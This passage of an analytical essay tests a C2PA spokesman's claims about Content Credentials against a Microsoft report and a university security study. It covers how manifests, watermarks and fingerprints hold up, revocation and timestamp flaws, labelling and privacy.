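Jenks later made bolder claims. At CSIS in 2023, he described provenance as a way to bind basic facts to a file, such as who published it or where a camera captured it, "in a way that's unforgeable". That October, the coalition launched an official icon, a small pin containing the letters "CR". In C2PA's *Introducing Official Content Credentials Icon* (2023), Jenks said the icon would help consumers make "quick, informed, and necessary decisions" about what they view and share.

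In his December 2024 interview with Avid, Jenks dismissed the question of whether AI had made an image and called the standard a "Swiss army knife". He said engineers see it as a security improvement, marketers as brand protection, and journalists as a way to keep attribution attached to their work. In Smith's *Fighting the fakes* (spring 2025), he added that Content Credentials are stronger when combined with watermarks and fingerprints, and that public education is "imperative".

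No later interview or talk seems to be public, and ITIF does not list him among the speakers for its March 2026 event. The best guide to his later views is a Microsoft technical report on which he is the third of twelve authors, and it is much more cautious than his interviews.

### Microsoft's test of its own methods

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, compared signed manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. Several of them, including Horvitz, Malvar and England, had worked on AMP, Microsoft's original prototype, and so had reason to want the technology to look good. The weaknesses they admit therefore deserve more weight than their praise for the C2PA.

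Each method has different weaknesses. A manifest holds the most detail and allows an exact check, but taking a screenshot removes it. A watermark survives most ordinary processing but carries little information, and attackers can sometimes remove it or copy it onto another picture. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and somebody has to pay for the fingerprint database.

The team then looked at how the methods work together under favourable conditions. They assumed that an online service makes a picture, signs it in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. After allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get. Twenty of these gave high confidence, and all twenty came down to two situations:

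- The manifest is still in the file, a trusted signer signed it, and its hash matches the picture.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the picture.

(Twenty out of 60 is not a success rate, because some combinations are much more common than others. For now, the authors expect most files to have no provenance to find.)

Both situations require an exact match, a serious limitation on social media. When a platform shrinks the newspaper's photograph, the hash stops matching. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the tool can no longer confirm that this is the picture the newspaper signed. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results, or at least clearly marking the others. The "durable" credential that Jenks described in 2025 would therefore often survive a platform only as a clue for investigators,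 unless the platform kept the manifest and signed its own smaller copy. Young's team suggests that platforms explore adding manifests when they alter a file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that people who can't rely on the exact hash fall back on watermarks and fingerprints, which are easier to fool.

The evidence supports Jenks least on fingerprints. He had said they strengthen a Content Credential, but in a report a year later he and his co-authors wrote that they were "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". They can still help an investigator who compares the pictures by eye. The two statements are compatible, but the later one is much more useful to a company deciding what to build.

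The high-confidence results also assume that signing happens online. On an ordinary computer, the owner can alter any program, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can stop a thief from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop the wrong program from using the key. Such a program could produce a manifest with a valid signature and a matching hash but false contents.

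Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect when someone has removed their built-in protections. Some expensive cameras have protected chips, but Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence. This is a problem for a standard meant to show that a photograph came from a camera. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the people who most need offline signing may be those recording events where the internet is unreliable. Version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device is, but at the time of the report there was no guidance on how to explain this to viewers.

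### Do the icon and labels help people decide?

One of the attacks in the Microsoft report works without any false statement. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the tool truthfully records the change. If a website then displays only "AI-modified", the real photograph looks fake. The same thing could happen to the newspaper's picture of the demonstration without an attacker, since anyone who wanted to dismiss it could point to the label it got for its AI sky.

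The authors' remedy is to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed. This supports Jenks's view that the useful question is which parts AI altered. In *Where are you from*, his co-author Paquin (2025) likewise argues that "AI or not" matters less than where a file came from, who made it, and how it has changed.

But this is hard to reconcile with his claim about the icon. A thumbnail, a marked region and a list of edits take longer to read than a two-letter pin. The pin shows only that there is a credential to open, so a quick decision is likely to be poorly informed. Anyone can also paste a copy of the pin onto a picture that has no credential.

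There is little evidence on whether the icon helps people make better decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) endorses Jenks's view that Content Credentials can help people make informed decisions, but did not test it. More than two years after the icon's launch, Young and colleagues listed basic questions for future research, such as how people react to a mixture of files with and without credentials. Platforms often hide the credentials, so most people have had little chance to learn what the icon means.

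Jenks was also right that the industry lacks words for AI edits. Phone apps now touch up pictures with AI without the owner noticing, and the Microsoft team found no simple way to separate such touch-ups from edits that change a picture's meaning. Lawmakers, meanwhile, mostly ask the question that Jenks called "passe". According to the team, the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to make their output detectable as "AI-generated or manipulated". From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show when reliable provenance data indicates that AI made or "substantially altered" something. Without agreed terms for AI edits, somebody will have to decide what "substantially" means.

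### Is it secure?

The claim that provenance is "unforgeable" is the one the evidence supports least. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the standard's security in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools, and an early version of the Conformance Program. They also built a formal model of the main protocols to work out logically what an attacker could do.

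The researchers judged the system against five goals. Two come from the C2PA, which claims that a checking tool can detect tampering with a manifest and changes to the file outside any parts the signer chose to leave unprotected. The researchers added three they consider essential. The signer and the checking tool should agree on the time of signing, different tools should give the same result, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that the system met none of the five.

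The most damaging flaw is that the standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. An issuer revokes a certificate to cancel it after someone has stolen or misused its key. In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate that November. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still displayed the signature as valid. Another approved tool displayed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

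The C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows, asking an online service about a particular certificate, can reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues want mandatory checks against lists of revoked certificates, but the standard forbids using such lists. Their approach would be safer, and it would also be more private because a tool can download a whole list without revealing which certificate it is checking.

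The recorded time and location were also vulnerable. The signed data does not refer to the separate timestamp that is supposed to prove when the signing happened, so an attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed. The researchers propose putting a timestamped statement inside the signed data. They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had left the location unprotected so that people could remove it later for privacy. The researchers propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to handle removals. Jenks had listed location among the facts that provenance could bind to a picture, and the Pixel 10 had met the Conformance Program's higher security level.

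Some credentials stop working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

A further security finding, in August 2026, concerned Android cameras.

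One of the standard's main drafters told the World Privacy Forum in an earlier interview that most demonstrations of forgery exposed faulty products, perhaps built on old versions, rather than faults in the specification. That fairly describes how the Nikon camera came to sign an AI image. It doesn't explain why tools kept accepting the certificate, since the specification let them skip the check, and it doesn't cover the timestamp problem, which is in the specification itself. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

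The Conformance Program is the coalition's broader answer. Young and colleagues call it a foundation for high-confidence checking, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves, sets no security requirements for checking tools and doesn't inspect source code. They want independent audits. Their study looked at version 0.1 of the programme, so later rules may be stricter, but they repeated the criticism in April 2026.

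These attacks exploited the way the standard used cryptography, not the cryptography itself, which the researchers consider sound. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until the C2PA fixes the flaws. This advice seems right for any use that depends on when or where someone took a picture. A newspaper that signs finished stories on its own servers runs less risk, although someone who stole its key could impersonate it to any tool that doesn't check for revocation.

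### Attribution and brand protection

Jenks's claim about attribution was already out of date when he made it. Since version 2.0, Content Credentials can carry a journalist's byline only with the separate identity assertion.

There is even less evidence about brand protection. The Microsoft team did an internal analysis of how far manifests, watermarks and fingerprints might reduce 14 kinds of harm, including damage to companies' reputations. They expected little benefit from any of the three for some kinds of harm, but they don't say which kinds.

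The most persuasive example Jenks gave, in his remarks at CSIS, was a phone app built by Microsoft and Truepic. A Ukrainian group, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, used it to photograph war damage to cultural sites. Jenks said the aim was to stop "bad actors" from dismissing the pictures as altered. According to Ho, in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, the prototype led to the tools that Microsoft offered to campaigns and newsrooms in 2024. The conditions suited the technology unusually well, because the photographers wanted to prove where their pictures came from and could give them to people with a reason to check. But when Jenks spoke, using the pictures to hold anyone to account was still a hope.

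### Privacy, and the cost of opting out

A Content Credential can include the time, exact location and device details. With the identity specification, it can also link to a social media account or a government ID. The World Privacy Forum points out that this information is meant for every system that handles the file, as well as the person looking at a label. An election specialist who had tested the technology warned that metadata identifying a phone and its owner could expose people to persecution.

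The coalition's main reply is that people can choose. The C2PA (2025) describes adoption as "opt-in", and when it announced its icon it said that anything related to identity was "always optional". Creators can later remove some sensitive details, but not the record of edits, and the manifest shows that they removed something. But the C2PA can't force companies to respect these choices. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, reports that TikTok opts its users in automatically. In its own assessment of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, the coalition acknowledges that governments could use certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. Moving identity out of the core standard reduces the risk for people who don't use the additional specification, but not for those whose government or employer insists on it. Microsoft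 has released a prototype that would let people sign files without revealing who they are.

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, is a C2PA member, and the C2PA drew on its work for the harms assessment. In March 2025, WITNESS warned of a "great digital divide" between content with provenance and content without it. Real footage of an atrocity might look suspicious just because it was filmed on a phone that doesn't record provenance.

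Jenks told Ho in October 2024 that people "may become more skeptical of material that lacks specific provenance information". Adobe's Andy Parsons had already both predicted and endorsed this scepticism at CSIS, saying that consumers would learn to treat such material sceptically, "as they should". If they are right, the reply that credentials are optional gets weaker as the standard succeeds, because anyone who opts out will lose credibility.

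The trust list raises a similar worry. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum asked who decides which signers to trust, and Goldman noted that small outlets and independent creators could lose out if they aren't on it. The Conformance Program partly addresses this concern because a freelance photographer with an approved phone doesn't need personal approval, but a small outlet that wants to sign with its own software still has to qualify.

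By 2026 Jenks had put his name to a Microsoft report that is closer to the position of WITNESS, whose essay it cites. In the report, Young and colleagues call for better displays and public education so that people don't dismiss real pictures that have no credentials. They suggest that checking tools might eventually show when they can't establish where a file came from.

### Origin and truth

Even a perfectly secure record of origin doesn't show whether content is true. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that used Content Credentials to present a video as verified, then had to issue a correction because a social media user had misleadingly added older, unrelated footage. The C2PA replies that its standard doesn't determine whether content is true. People must decide for themselves how far to trust the signer.

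Jenks had said much the same at CSIS, where he distinguished transparency from trust: "Newspapers don't choose who trust them. I choose who I trust." So the objection applies less to him than to some of the coalition's publicity. Seven months after that speech, the C2PA introduced its icon as "the signal of trustworthy digital content", and a viewer who took that literally would have trusted the misleading video.
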